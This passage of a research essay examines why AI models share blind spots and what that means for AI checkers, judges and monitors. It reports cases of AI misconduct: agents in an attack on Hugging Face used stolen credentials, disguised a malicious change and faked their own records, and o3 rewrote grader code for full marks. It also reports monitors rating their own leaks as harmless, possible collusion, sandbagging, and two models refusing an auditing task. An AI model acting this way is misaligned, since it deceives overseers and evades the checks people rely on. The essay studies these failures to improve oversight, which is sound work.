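Steven van der Baan of the security firm NCC Group thinks this danger is general. In *The Symmetry Problem* (2026), he starts from the premises that AI tools for attack and defence learn from the same public record of vulnerabilities, such as catalogues, research papers and bug bounty reports, and that this record leaves out flaws peculiar to one application. He infers that tools on both sides are weak at finding such flaws, so a person who understands the business can exploit them unopposed. A firm that buys AI defence because attackers have AI may then wrongly think it has covered the whole risk.

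One example is a missing ownership check. A customer might change the invoice number in a web request and receive someone else's invoice. The request is well formed and the server answers normally, so an automated scanner marks it as clean. To detect the flaw, the scanner would need a rule that customers may see only their own invoices.

It is fair to say that scanners that match known patterns draw on the same sources. This is less true of language models, which learn from much more than vulnerability records and can read an application's own code and documentation during a search. The records plausibly omit flaws specific to one firm, such as a flaw in its discount rules, because these are hard to describe in a form useful to others. But it is doubtful that the tools are weak as a result. A model that has learned what a login page is for may notice a way around it without having seen a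 published example.

Van der Baan offers some direct evidence that AI is weak at finding some kinds of software flaws. He quotes Michiel Prins, a co-founder of the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, who said that flaws in business logic are very hard for AI to detect because it has to understand what the application is meant to do. He also notes that in 2024 all the confirmed finds of Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding vulnerabilities, were memory errors.

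Van der Baan's most striking evidence, a fall in success rates from 87% on documented vulnerabilities to 13% in realistic conditions, combines results from two separate tests that do not measure that difference. Both figures come from *The Rise of AI Pentesting Agents* (Cankurt, 2026). The 87% is GPT-4's result in a 2024 study that gave it a description of each vulnerability. The 13% comes from *CVE-Bench* (2025), whose 40 tasks all use vulnerabilities from a public catalogue, so neither test covered undocumented flaws. The 13% was also out of date. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a score of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex on the original version of CVE-Bench in February 2026, four months before van der Baan's article, although auditors had found problems with how that version judged success.

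Better evidence, however, suggests that AI can find undocumented flaws. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found many logic flaws in web applications, including ways to become an administrator without logging in and to enter an account without its password. Anthropic says the model reliably distinguishes what code is supposed to do from what it does, though logic flaws are harder to confirm than memory errors.

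A narrower version of van der Baan's claim is still consistent with this evidence. A login page has much the same purpose everywhere, but a hospital might have a rule that night-shift pharmacists may approve prescriptions but not amend them. If only the staff know that rule, neither the attacker's model nor the hospital's can check the code against it. The hospital, however, can write the rule down and give it to its own model, which an outside attacker usually cannot do. Van der Baan's unopposed human attacker is therefore a danger mainly to firms that have neither recorded their rules nor had people test the software.

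### When a shared blind spot does harm

A blind spot that the checker shares with the producer does harm without any attacker. The firm's accounts are wrong whether or not anyone notices the outdated tax rule. A vulnerability, however, lets nobody in until somebody finds it. In the example with similar searches, the 870 vulnerabilities that neither side finds cause no break-ins as long as nobody else searches. Chatbot failures fall in between, since ordinary users can stumble on them.

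Such safety can end suddenly. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old vulnerability in FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers, that let anyone on the internet take complete control of an affected machine. If an attacker had been the first to use a model that could find it, the years it went undiscovered would have given no protection. A defender who adopts the new model at the same time must again race the attacker, with old vulnerabilities to fix as well as new ones.

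Repeating a search helps only if the model has some chance of finding what it missed. Majumdar and Chavan prove that if every remaining vulnerability has a chance of at least ε of being found in each round, and repairs work and last, a defender needs on average at most N/ε rounds to fix all N. With 100 vulnerabilities and a 1% chance for each, that is at most 10,000 rounds, which may be practical for an automated search. Gutmann saw results vary between runs, which suggests that repeating a search would catch some misses. But if the model has no chance of recognising a vulnerability, ε is zero and the bound no longer holds. The defender then needs a person, a different model or a newly written rule that can expose the vulnerability before an attacker finds it.

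## Why AI models make the same mistakes, and how often

A firm's accounting model and the model that checks it might both apply an outdated tax rule because they learned it from the same web pages, one trained on the other's answers, or both consulted the same old manual. Each cause would need a different fix. Some causes of shared mistakes arise while developers train the models, and others while people use them. Mistakes also coincide because some cases are hard for almost any system, as Eckhardt and Lee's proof predicts.

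### Causes in training

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. If most web pages about a tax allowance still give last year's figure, models trained on those pages will tend to repeat it, whoever built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found tentative evidence of this in forecasts by three models. The models overrated the chance of events more in some subjects than in others, and human forecasters had shown a similar pattern before ChatGPT existed. The models may have learned it from people's writing, but the comparison covers only five subject areas.

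Models built from the same base model have more in common than models that share only training text, because they also share weights (the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns). In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested models as judges picking the better of two answers. Two judges trained from the same model, with only the random seed changed, had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

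Developers also train models on other models' outputs, which cost less than answers written by people. If the first model's answers contain the outdated tax rule, the second will learn it directly. To prevent this, a developer might remove every answer that mentions the rule, but research on subliminal learning suggests that the second model can still pick up some of the first model's traits from the answers that remain.

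### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up another model's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait. Their experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. They train a "student" on the remaining sequences. The student starts from the same base model and never sees the instruction about cats.
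4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 25,800 sequences. They trained one student by adjusting only a very small set of added weights, and it named the cat 87% of the time. They trained another on the same sequences by adjusting all of its weights, and it named the cat 3% of the time.

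Cloud and colleagues proposed an explanation that depends on the teacher and student having the same starting weights. Each weight in a network can affect many behaviours, so a change that makes the teacher favour cats also slightly changes which numbers it produces. Training the student to match those numbers can change its weights in similar ways, which gives it the same preference. In an unrelated model, the changes that reproduce the numbers may have nothing to do with cats.

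*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) contains evidence that fits this account. An instruction such as the one about cats produces a characteristic pattern of activity inside a model. One model's pattern helped to predict the number sequences of another model in the same family, but not those of models in other families.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much sharing is necessary by training thousands of small student models and comparing them with control students whose teachers had no preference. The second column below gives the share of students that had a higher probability of naming the teacher's animal than any control. The third gives the median rise in that probability among those students.

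| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither starting weights nor order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Not even the architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

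A shared base model is therefore not strictly necessary, but the effect is much weaker without one.

The effect also depends on how the student is trained and instructed. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that it depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights. They found that it could vanish if the student's opening instruction changed after training. In one test, a student named the wolf in about 50% of answers with the instruction it had trained on and about 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. Feng and colleagues accept that the training method matters but reject the claim that the effect is an artefact of it. Full retraining also passes on the preference if the student sees enough number sequences, which Tang and colleagues observed too.

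The danger for oversight is greatest when a developer trains a checker on the outputs of the model it will check, especially if both started from the same base model. But these experiments passed on simple preferences, such as a liking for cats, which are very different from a blind spot about tax. Wrong answers left in the training data can spread without a hidden signal, and they probably account for more of the mistakes that models share.

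### Causes in use

Two unrelated models can make the same mistake if both rely on the same misleading document. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), a Llama model judged English claims correctly 80% of the time when given sound evidence. Its accuracy fell to 22% when researchers edited the most relevant evidence to mislead it. A checker that consulted the same edited page could be misled in the same way.

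There is only weak direct support for the seemingly obvious idea that models fail together more often when they are given the same wrong evidence. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) tested groups of models with either the same wrong evidence or separate pieces of wrong evidence, keeping the amount of error equal. Sharing the evidence had a modest effect in an older group of nine models. In a newer group of six, the result was compatible with no effect, but that test had only 100 questions and could easily have missed an effect.

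An ambiguous instruction can also lead models to make the same mistake. Suppose a shop tells an agent to delete duplicate customer records, and the agent deletes one of two records for John Smith at the same address, which belong to a father and son. A checker given the same instruction may approve the deletion. Zinner found that joint failures became 4.3 times as common when models received severely conflicting instructions. Those instructions were a stress test, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary vagueness.

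Using the same examples in every prompt can correlate a model's errors across questions. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no pattern in which questions one model got right or wrong together when it answered each question independently. A pattern appeared when all the questions in a run shared the same worked examples or random seed.

Models can also fail together because they share a supplier. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) studied 38 model configurations, 29 of them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. An outage at OpenRouter would have made all 29 unavailable at once.

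Usage policies can have the same effect without an outage, as when several American models refused to help Hugging Face in July. A refusal is visible, unlike a missed problem, but it becomes dangerous if a firm's software treats it the same as finding no problem.

### Measuring shared errors

Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right. Error consistency, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image-recognition systems with people, corrects for this:

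error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, two models agree if both are right or both are wrong. The measure is 0 if they agree as often as independent models would, and 1 if they always agree.

Suppose two models are each right in 90% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be right in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong in 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree by chance in 82%. If they actually agree in 90% of cases, their error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

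Out of 100 cases, the two models disagree in ten, so each is wrong alone in five and both are wrong in another five. Independent models would both be wrong in only one. When one of these models fails, the other has a 50% chance of failing too. For two equally accurate models, error consistency equals the correlation r in the formula for two checkers.

Error consistency does not distinguish between different wrong answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It has the same form as error consistency, but counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same.

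Suppose every question in the example has four options and each model puts all its confidence in one of them. Independent models that were both wrong would choose the same wrong option a third of the time, so chance agreement falls slightly, to 81.3%. CAPA is 0.46 if the two models choose the same wrong option in all five of their joint failures, and 0.20 if they choose different ones every time. Error consistency is 0.44 in both cases.

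If a checker works out a problem for itself and reaches a different wrong answer from the producer, the disagreement still gives a person a reason to look. When both reach the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement to prompt a review.

CAPA also uses the probability that a model gives to each option. If one model puts 51% on the first of two options and another puts 51% on the second, their final answers differ but their probabilities are nearly identical. CAPA measures agreement as the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities.

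### Results for models from 2024 and earlier

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether models become more alike as they improve. They took 130 models from a public leaderboard, nearly all of them now old, and sorted them into five groups by accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers, so that models built on one another would not distort the result. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. This worried Goel and colleagues because they had also found that AI judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves.

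*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

They then estimated how a pair's agreement varied with each feature of the models, holding the others constant. Pairs from the same developer agreed 6.6 percentage points more on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 points more on the smaller one. Pairs with the same base architecture agreed 7.6 points more on the larger leaderboard, the only one with that information. Accuracy mattered more than the developer on the smaller leaderboard, where agreement was about 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy.

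Some pairs of models almost always gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two of Meta's models did so 97% of the time, which makes sense because one is a version of the other that can also read images. But a Google model and a model from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A customer who bought one to check the other could not have guessed from the makers' names that their errors would overlap so much.

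Random guessing is too low a baseline for judging how often models make the same mistake, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it was a tempting one that lawyers might also choose. Ali found another cause in 24 models, a preference for particular answer letters, though this came mostly from one very small model.

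In forecasting, models state a probability instead of choosing from fixed options. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with known outcomes from 2019 to 2025. A model's error was its stated probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude and at about 0.75 and 0.74 for the other two pairs, an average of 0.77. After Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training, the average correlation across the remaining 414 was 0.78. All three models tended to overestimate the chance of "yes".

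Some of this 0.77 correlation must come from events that nobody could have foreseen. If two forecasters both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors are identical on every toss, even though neither has made a mistake. Luck cannot explain all of the correlation, because the human crowd on Metaculus had only about half the models' average squared error on the same questions. Spiro notes that the errors of individual human forecasters usually correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from these questions.

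### Results for current models

The strongest models of 2026 still share many errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, on 400 pairs of answers. The models picked the better answer 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation was 0.20 for five small models that anyone can download.

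Stronger models can have more correlated errors and still fail together less often, because each one fails less often. According to the formula for two checkers, two of the leading models in this test would both be wrong on about 5% of the pairs, and two of the small models on about 16%. But once the first model has failed, a second opinion is less useful among the leading models, because the second model would also be wrong about 60% of the time, compared with about 47% for the small models.

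In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found lower but still substantial correlations among 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The correlations averaged 0.46 on a mix of fairly easy tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Tieman and Markou, whose models included GPT-5.6, accounted for tempting wrong options by using as a baseline how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincided. Across ten sets of questions, models still shared wrong answers more often than this baseline predicted.

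Better models are not always more alike. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the two best performers on 62 tasks, versions of Claude and Gemini, had an error correlation of 0.12, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) examined forecasts by newer models than Spiro's. Grok 4 was the third most accurate on its own, but it was the hardest to replace in a combined forecast because its predictions correlated so little with the others'.

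Sharing a maker is a poor guide to which models will fail together. Chen found slightly higher correlations within a family than between families, 0.53 compared with 0.46 on the easier tests and 0.40 compared with 0.38 on the harder one. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between leading models from the same company and those from different companies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimating unknown quantities. Their errors correlated at about 0.65 by measures that extreme values do not distort, with no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families.

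Models that differ in ability seem to make less correlated errors. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the errors of a leading model and a small one had an average correlation of 0.07. The difference in error rates explains only part of this low figure. If one model errs on 11% of cases and another on 34%, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.5, even if the weaker model fails wherever the stronger one does, but 0.07 is far below that limit.

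Stronger models might share more of their remaining errors because progress removes each model's individual errors faster than the errors models have in common. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic analysis of expert services, makes this assumption. A better model makes fewer arithmetic slips, for example, but it may still repeat a falsehood that appears all over the internet. The assumption is plausible, but it rests largely on the findings of Goel, Kim and their colleagues, so it is not separate evidence for the trend.

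Mistakes in the answer key could produce part of the same trend. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of a set of two-option questions, and two models are each truly right 95% of the time, with independent errors. Both models will appear wrong on nearly all of that 3%, which gives their errors an apparent correlation of about 0.33. As models improve, questions with a wrong key make up a larger share of their apparent errors. In the test of 15 small models, an audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions hardly changed the results. Small models make many real errors, however, so this finding may not hold for the best models.

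### How much is shared difficulty?

None of these correlations proves that models share a particular blind spot. The two safeguards in the earlier example had only their inputs in common, and differences in the inputs' difficulty produced a correlation of 0.39, about what Chen found on the harder test.

Zinner tried to remove the effect of question difficulty from the answers of 395 models to 27,842 questions. Before the adjustment, the median CAPA was 0.498. Afterward, the median correlation between the models' remaining errors was −0.018, or practically zero. Zinner then gave ten models 1,500 new questions and found that a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained between model families.

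*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) makes the same adjustment with more theory behind it. The paper reanalyzes two leaderboards used by Kim and colleagues, including Garg. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, then checks whether models agree more than those estimates predict. Most of the excess agreement shown by the methods of Goel, Kim and their colleagues disappears, and for some pairs of models it becomes slightly negative.

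Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty explains why similarity between models rises with capability. They judged difficulty unimportant because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Their check does not show how much of the overall similarity arises because some questions are harder than others.

Jo and colleagues do not conclude that the models are independent. Their adjustment has to rely on the models' own failures to identify hard questions. If every model has learned the same outdated tax rule, they will all fail the question about it, and the adjustment will attribute this to the question's difficulty instead of a shared mistake, even though a bookkeeper with this year's rules might find the question easy.

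Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by analysing OpenAI's models alone. These models presumably share much of their design and training data, but their errors looked unrelated after the adjustment. The correlation among them reappeared when the analysis included models from other companies, some of which succeeded where OpenAI's failed. A test that includes only similar models can therefore make them look independent. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible description of the questions can account for any pattern of joint failure, so a correlation of zero after adjustment is weak evidence of independence unless the adjustment is reasonable.

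Some similarity between the models remained on closer analysis. On the larger leaderboard, where many groups had contributed models, the models formed two clusters that matched neither their overall accuracy nor the kinds of question they were good at. The clusters appeared to follow shared origins, such as a common contributor or model family.

Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty but got a different result. The average correlation between leading models stayed at about 0.47 on one set of questions and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. But they measured difficulty by the failures of small models, which may not capture what makes a question hard for GPT-5.6 Sol. The result therefore doesn't show whether the leading models have learned the same falsehoods or just fail on the same questions because those questions are too hard for them.

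On balance, the evidence suggests that much of the correlation between models' errors on multiple-choice tests arises because some questions are hard for current language models in general. Researchers don't yet know how much of that difficulty comes from the questions themselves and how much from the models' shared training, and they can't find out by comparing models only with one another.

### The same harm, but different remedies

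A joint failure does the same harm whatever its cause, so someone deciding whether to rely on a checker should use the correlation before any adjustment for difficulty. The cause matters when a firm tries to reduce that harm. If both models learned the outdated rule from the same source, a checker with different training might catch the error. But if the accounts were wrong because a receipt was missing, another model would lack the same information.

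| Cause of the joint failures | A change that could help | A change that would probably not |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training data or base model | A checker with different training | Another copy of the same model |
| Training on the other model's outputs | Training the checker on answers from elsewhere | Removing only the visible mistakes from those outputs |
| The same misleading document | A second, independent source | A different model reading the same document |
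| The same ambiguous instruction | A clearer instruction | A different model with the same instruction |
| The same supplier or usage policy | A model that the firm runs itself | Another model from the same supplier |
| Hard cases | More information or a more capable checker | A similarly capable model from another company |

A firm that does not know why both models missed the same errors can collect some of those errors and recheck them, changing one thing at a time. If the same checker catches them when given a newer manual, the firm needs better documents and can keep its model. If every model fails but a clerk succeeds after calling the client, the file was missing a fact the models needed.

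## AI models that judge and investigate other AI models

Developers use language models to grade other models' answers, to label training data and to read the records that agents leave. To grade an answer, the judge model receives the question, the answer and a rubric, or written scoring instructions. It then scores the answer, or picks the better of two. Developers use models for this because simple programs cannot grade open-ended answers, such as a letter explaining a tax bill, and human graders are slow and expensive.

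Labelling works the same way, except that the verdicts become training data for another model, so the judge's mistakes can spread to that model instead of just making a test result wrong.

Agents' records are harder to judge because they can be too long for a model to read at once. When METR (2025) tested AI monitors on such records, it split each record into pieces and repeated the first five messages in every piece so the monitor could always see the task. The monitor then gave a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used longer rubrics with a definition of the misconduct, a procedure for deciding and worked examples. Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, drafted the rubrics, and people reviewed and partly rewrote them. Without that review, a model's blind spot could have affected both the rubrics and the verdicts.

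### Three reasons for approving bad work

A judge might approve accounts that rely on an outdated tax rule for any of three reasons, and each one calls for a different test:

| Reason | What happens | Change that should lower the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The judge has learned the same outdated rule | Give the judge this year's rules |
| Self-preference | The judge gives higher marks to text like its own | Reword the accounts without changing the figures |
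| Self-attribution bias | The judge gives higher marks to work presented as its own | Show the judge the same accounts in a new conversation |

Self-preference is not always a fault, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, as Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Attribution Bias*. Among the earlier studies they summarise, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing and linked this ability to self-preference, while Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to familiarity: a model gives higher marks to text it finds predictable, which includes its own. If familiarity is the cause, a judge can favour its own text without recognising it, and will also favour text from any model that writes in a similar way.

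One common precaution is to avoid having AI models judge closely related models. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes a system for ranking models that never lets a judge score a model from its own vendor. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but not the mistakes that models from different companies share.

### Higher marks for similar models

Goel and colleagues tested whether AI judges favour models that resemble them, regardless of developer. They put 8,707 hard questions to 39 models, once with answer options and once without. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and, with their CAPA measure, its similarity to each judge. The more similar a model was to a judge, the higher the judge marked it, with an average correlation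 of 0.84.

Much of the link between a judge's similarity to a model and the marks it gives is harmless, because a capable judge resembles capable models, and they deserve high marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Similarity therefore explained between 12% and 42% of the variation in marks that accuracy did not. The effect tended to be greater for small judges, but large ones showed it too. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, marked its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B right on 71% of questions and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B right on 67%. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. All nine judges date from 2024, so the size of the effect may differ in current models.

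Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human recruiters to favour candidates like themselves. But a judge with no preferences would produce the same pattern if it marked answers as right whenever they matched its own. Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly. Models A and B each answer 60 correctly, including 55 of the 70 the judge got right and 5 of the 30 it got wrong. Model A gives the same wrong answer as the judge 20 times, and model B does so 5 times. The judge will mark A at 75% and B at 60%, although they are equally accurate.

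Because CAPA reflects shared mistakes, the experiment cannot separate this kind of missing knowledge from a preference for familiar text. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because rewording the answers might remove a preference for familiar text but would not help when the judge model has the answer wrong. The experiment also did not prove that similarity causes the higher marks. That would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which the researchers describe as an open problem.

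### What a weaker model can teach

When one model labels training data for another, similarity between the two limits what the second can learn. Burns and colleagues showed that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker model, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation. This is encouraging for efforts to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, but the gains varied a lot between tasks, and nobody knew why.

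Goel and colleagues examined whether a larger model's gains from training on a smaller model's labels depend on the mistakes the two models make. They paired each of four small supervisors with each of three larger students and trained the 12 pairs on 15 language tasks. The supervisors, which had already been trained on the task, were right 79.2% of the time on average. The students started at 75.1% and reached 82.5% after training on the supervisors' labels. They gained most on tasks where supervisor and student had made different mistakes. The correlation between the similarity of their mistakes and the student's gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

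To find out where the gains came from, Goel and colleagues also trained each student on the correct answers. This raised accuracy to 86.3%, which earlier work had treated as the maximum for a student. The student trained on the weak supervisor's labels correctly answered 42.2% of the test questions that this version got wrong and the supervisor got right. The researchers take this as evidence that the student learned something from the supervisor that it didn't already know. Some of these successes may be luck, since any two training runs will differ on borderline questions. The researchers estimate that students could reach at most 89.2% if they combined everything the supervisor knows with everything they know themselves.

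The students also resisted many of their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor got a question wrong but a student trained on correct answers got it right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time. It could do this because it had knowledge that the supervisor lacked. If both had learned the outdated tax rule, the labels would have confirmed the student's mistake. But the largest students had only about nine billion parameters, and the tasks had known answers, so it is uncertain how well these results apply to leading models.

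### Rating one's own work

A programmer may ask a coding agent to fix a fault and then, in the same conversation, ask whether the fix is safe to use. Khullar and colleagues tested whether a model judges its work more leniently in that position. They kept the work the same and changed only where it appeared:

- In the baseline format, the model saw the work in a new conversation, as something that a user had submitted.
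- In the previous-turn format, the work appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model produced the work and rated it in a single reply.

The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, mainly on four sets of coding and computer-use tasks. In one set, the models wrote patches for real software faults and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests then showed which patches worked.

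The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, it scored 0.99, which means it put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order. Its score fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and to 0.89, or about 11 wrong pairs in 100, in the same-turn format, where it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. The drop came mostly from higher ratings for bad patches.

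The bias was strongest when a model rated something it had actually produced, in a conversation that showed it doing so. The change of format alone does not explain the drop, because Claude Sonnet 4 still scored 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches in formats that presented them as Claude's own. Telling a model who had written a patch also had little effect, usually shifting its average rating by less than half a point out of ten.

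A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of other models' patches may therefore miss the problem. Han advises measuring a checker on the errors of the system it will check, and that advice applies here even when the two are the same model.

The bias also affected judgements about safety. Khullar and colleagues planted comments encouraging insecure code in program files, then kept the patches in which the model had followed them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as its own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes sent confidential documents to outsiders. It rated some of these leaks 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when asked about them as its own actions. Swings towards rating its own actions as riskier were five to ten times less common. Letting a model reason more before answering did not consistently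 reduce the bias.

Khullar and colleagues think deliberate scheming is very unlikely in these models, though an observer might easily mistake this behavior for a cover-up. They point out that a monitor can fail in ways that look like collusion without any intent to deceive. The same model will often report the fault if someone asks in a new conversation, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failure either.

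Starting a new conversation is an easy fix, although it costs more because the provider can no longer reuse the computation from the original one. GPT-5, which scored 0.99, could recognise nearly all the bad patches it had written, so a model does not necessarily miss its own mistakes when it reviews its work. But the tests involved short tasks, and only the coding test had an independent measure of which judgements were correct. The bias also did not appear in every model in every setting. When the models rated the harm in pre-written answers to ethical questions, seven of the ten were on average stricter with answers presented as their own.

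### The AI analysts in the July investigation

The METR and Redwood investigators faced a version of this problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the attack on Hugging Face. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol, and nearly all the rest were copies of OpenAI's unreleased research model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of how the AI analysts performed.

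Sol did most of the work at every stage. The investigators ran twelve sweeps through the full set of transcripts, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or evading security checks. Sol picked out the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5, using a rubric that the investigators had developed with AI help. Other copies of Sol then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote reports. These reports ran to well over a thousand pages, were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators read many messages and parts of transcripts themselves, but Sol had usually chosen which ones. They tried to check Sol's work but say that in practice they had to defer to it substantially.

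The investigators caught some errors, though not always quickly. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early sweep for deception missed that agents had faked entries in their own records, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The investigators found examples in follow-up work and added a sweep for tampering, which led them to at least 96 cases. Sol did well on a narrower task with a result that people could check, tracing 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that had written them.

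The investigators also found that Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a false, innocent-looking description. Sol's report did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning. It reasoned that the other agents on the message board had approved the change and that, for all the agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved it too.

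The investigators saw no outright lie in either report and had no specific evidence that the analysts had deliberately downplayed the deception. But a second opinion from the same model had made the account worse. The investigators feared that the stories Sol selected portrayed the agents' reasoning too charitably or exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated they were. They also could not rule out deliberate deception. Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more inclined to collude.

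The investigators did not compare Sol with an analyst from another model family, so they cannot show whether it was lenient because it was reading about itself and a close relative. Any language model might drift towards an agent's point of view after reading millions of words of that agent's reasoning. Self-attribution bias is not an obvious explanation, since the analysts presumably read the transcripts as documents and not as their own earlier replies. The instructions also mattered, because changing them somewhat improved the results. A fair test would give the same transcripts to Sol, a comparable model from another company and human readers, and count how many known deceptions each failed to report.

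The investigators defend using AI by saying that a similar investigation in the time available would have been "completely infeasible" without it. They also think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but nobody had that much time. The lack of time was a good reason to use AI, but not to use a model that took part in the attack. A second analyst from an unrelated model family might have described the malicious change more plainly.

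### How much misconduct AI auditors catch

The July investigators could list errors that they had found, but they had no answer key and so could not work out a miss rate. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, were able to measure one because they used agent records that METR had already labelled. The records cover two kinds of misconduct:

- Reward hacking is cheating to get a good score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's o3 model, asked to build a system for solving programming problems, found that it shared some code with the program that would grade it. It changed that code so that every submission would get full marks.
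- Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability. A model might do this to hide a dangerous skill, for example, so that its developer does not restrict it.

Hall and Thompson tested five models as auditors: GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had used, and the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused the task. At a threshold where 5% of good records raised a false alarm, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In 2025, METR's best monitors had caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging at the same false-alarm rate.

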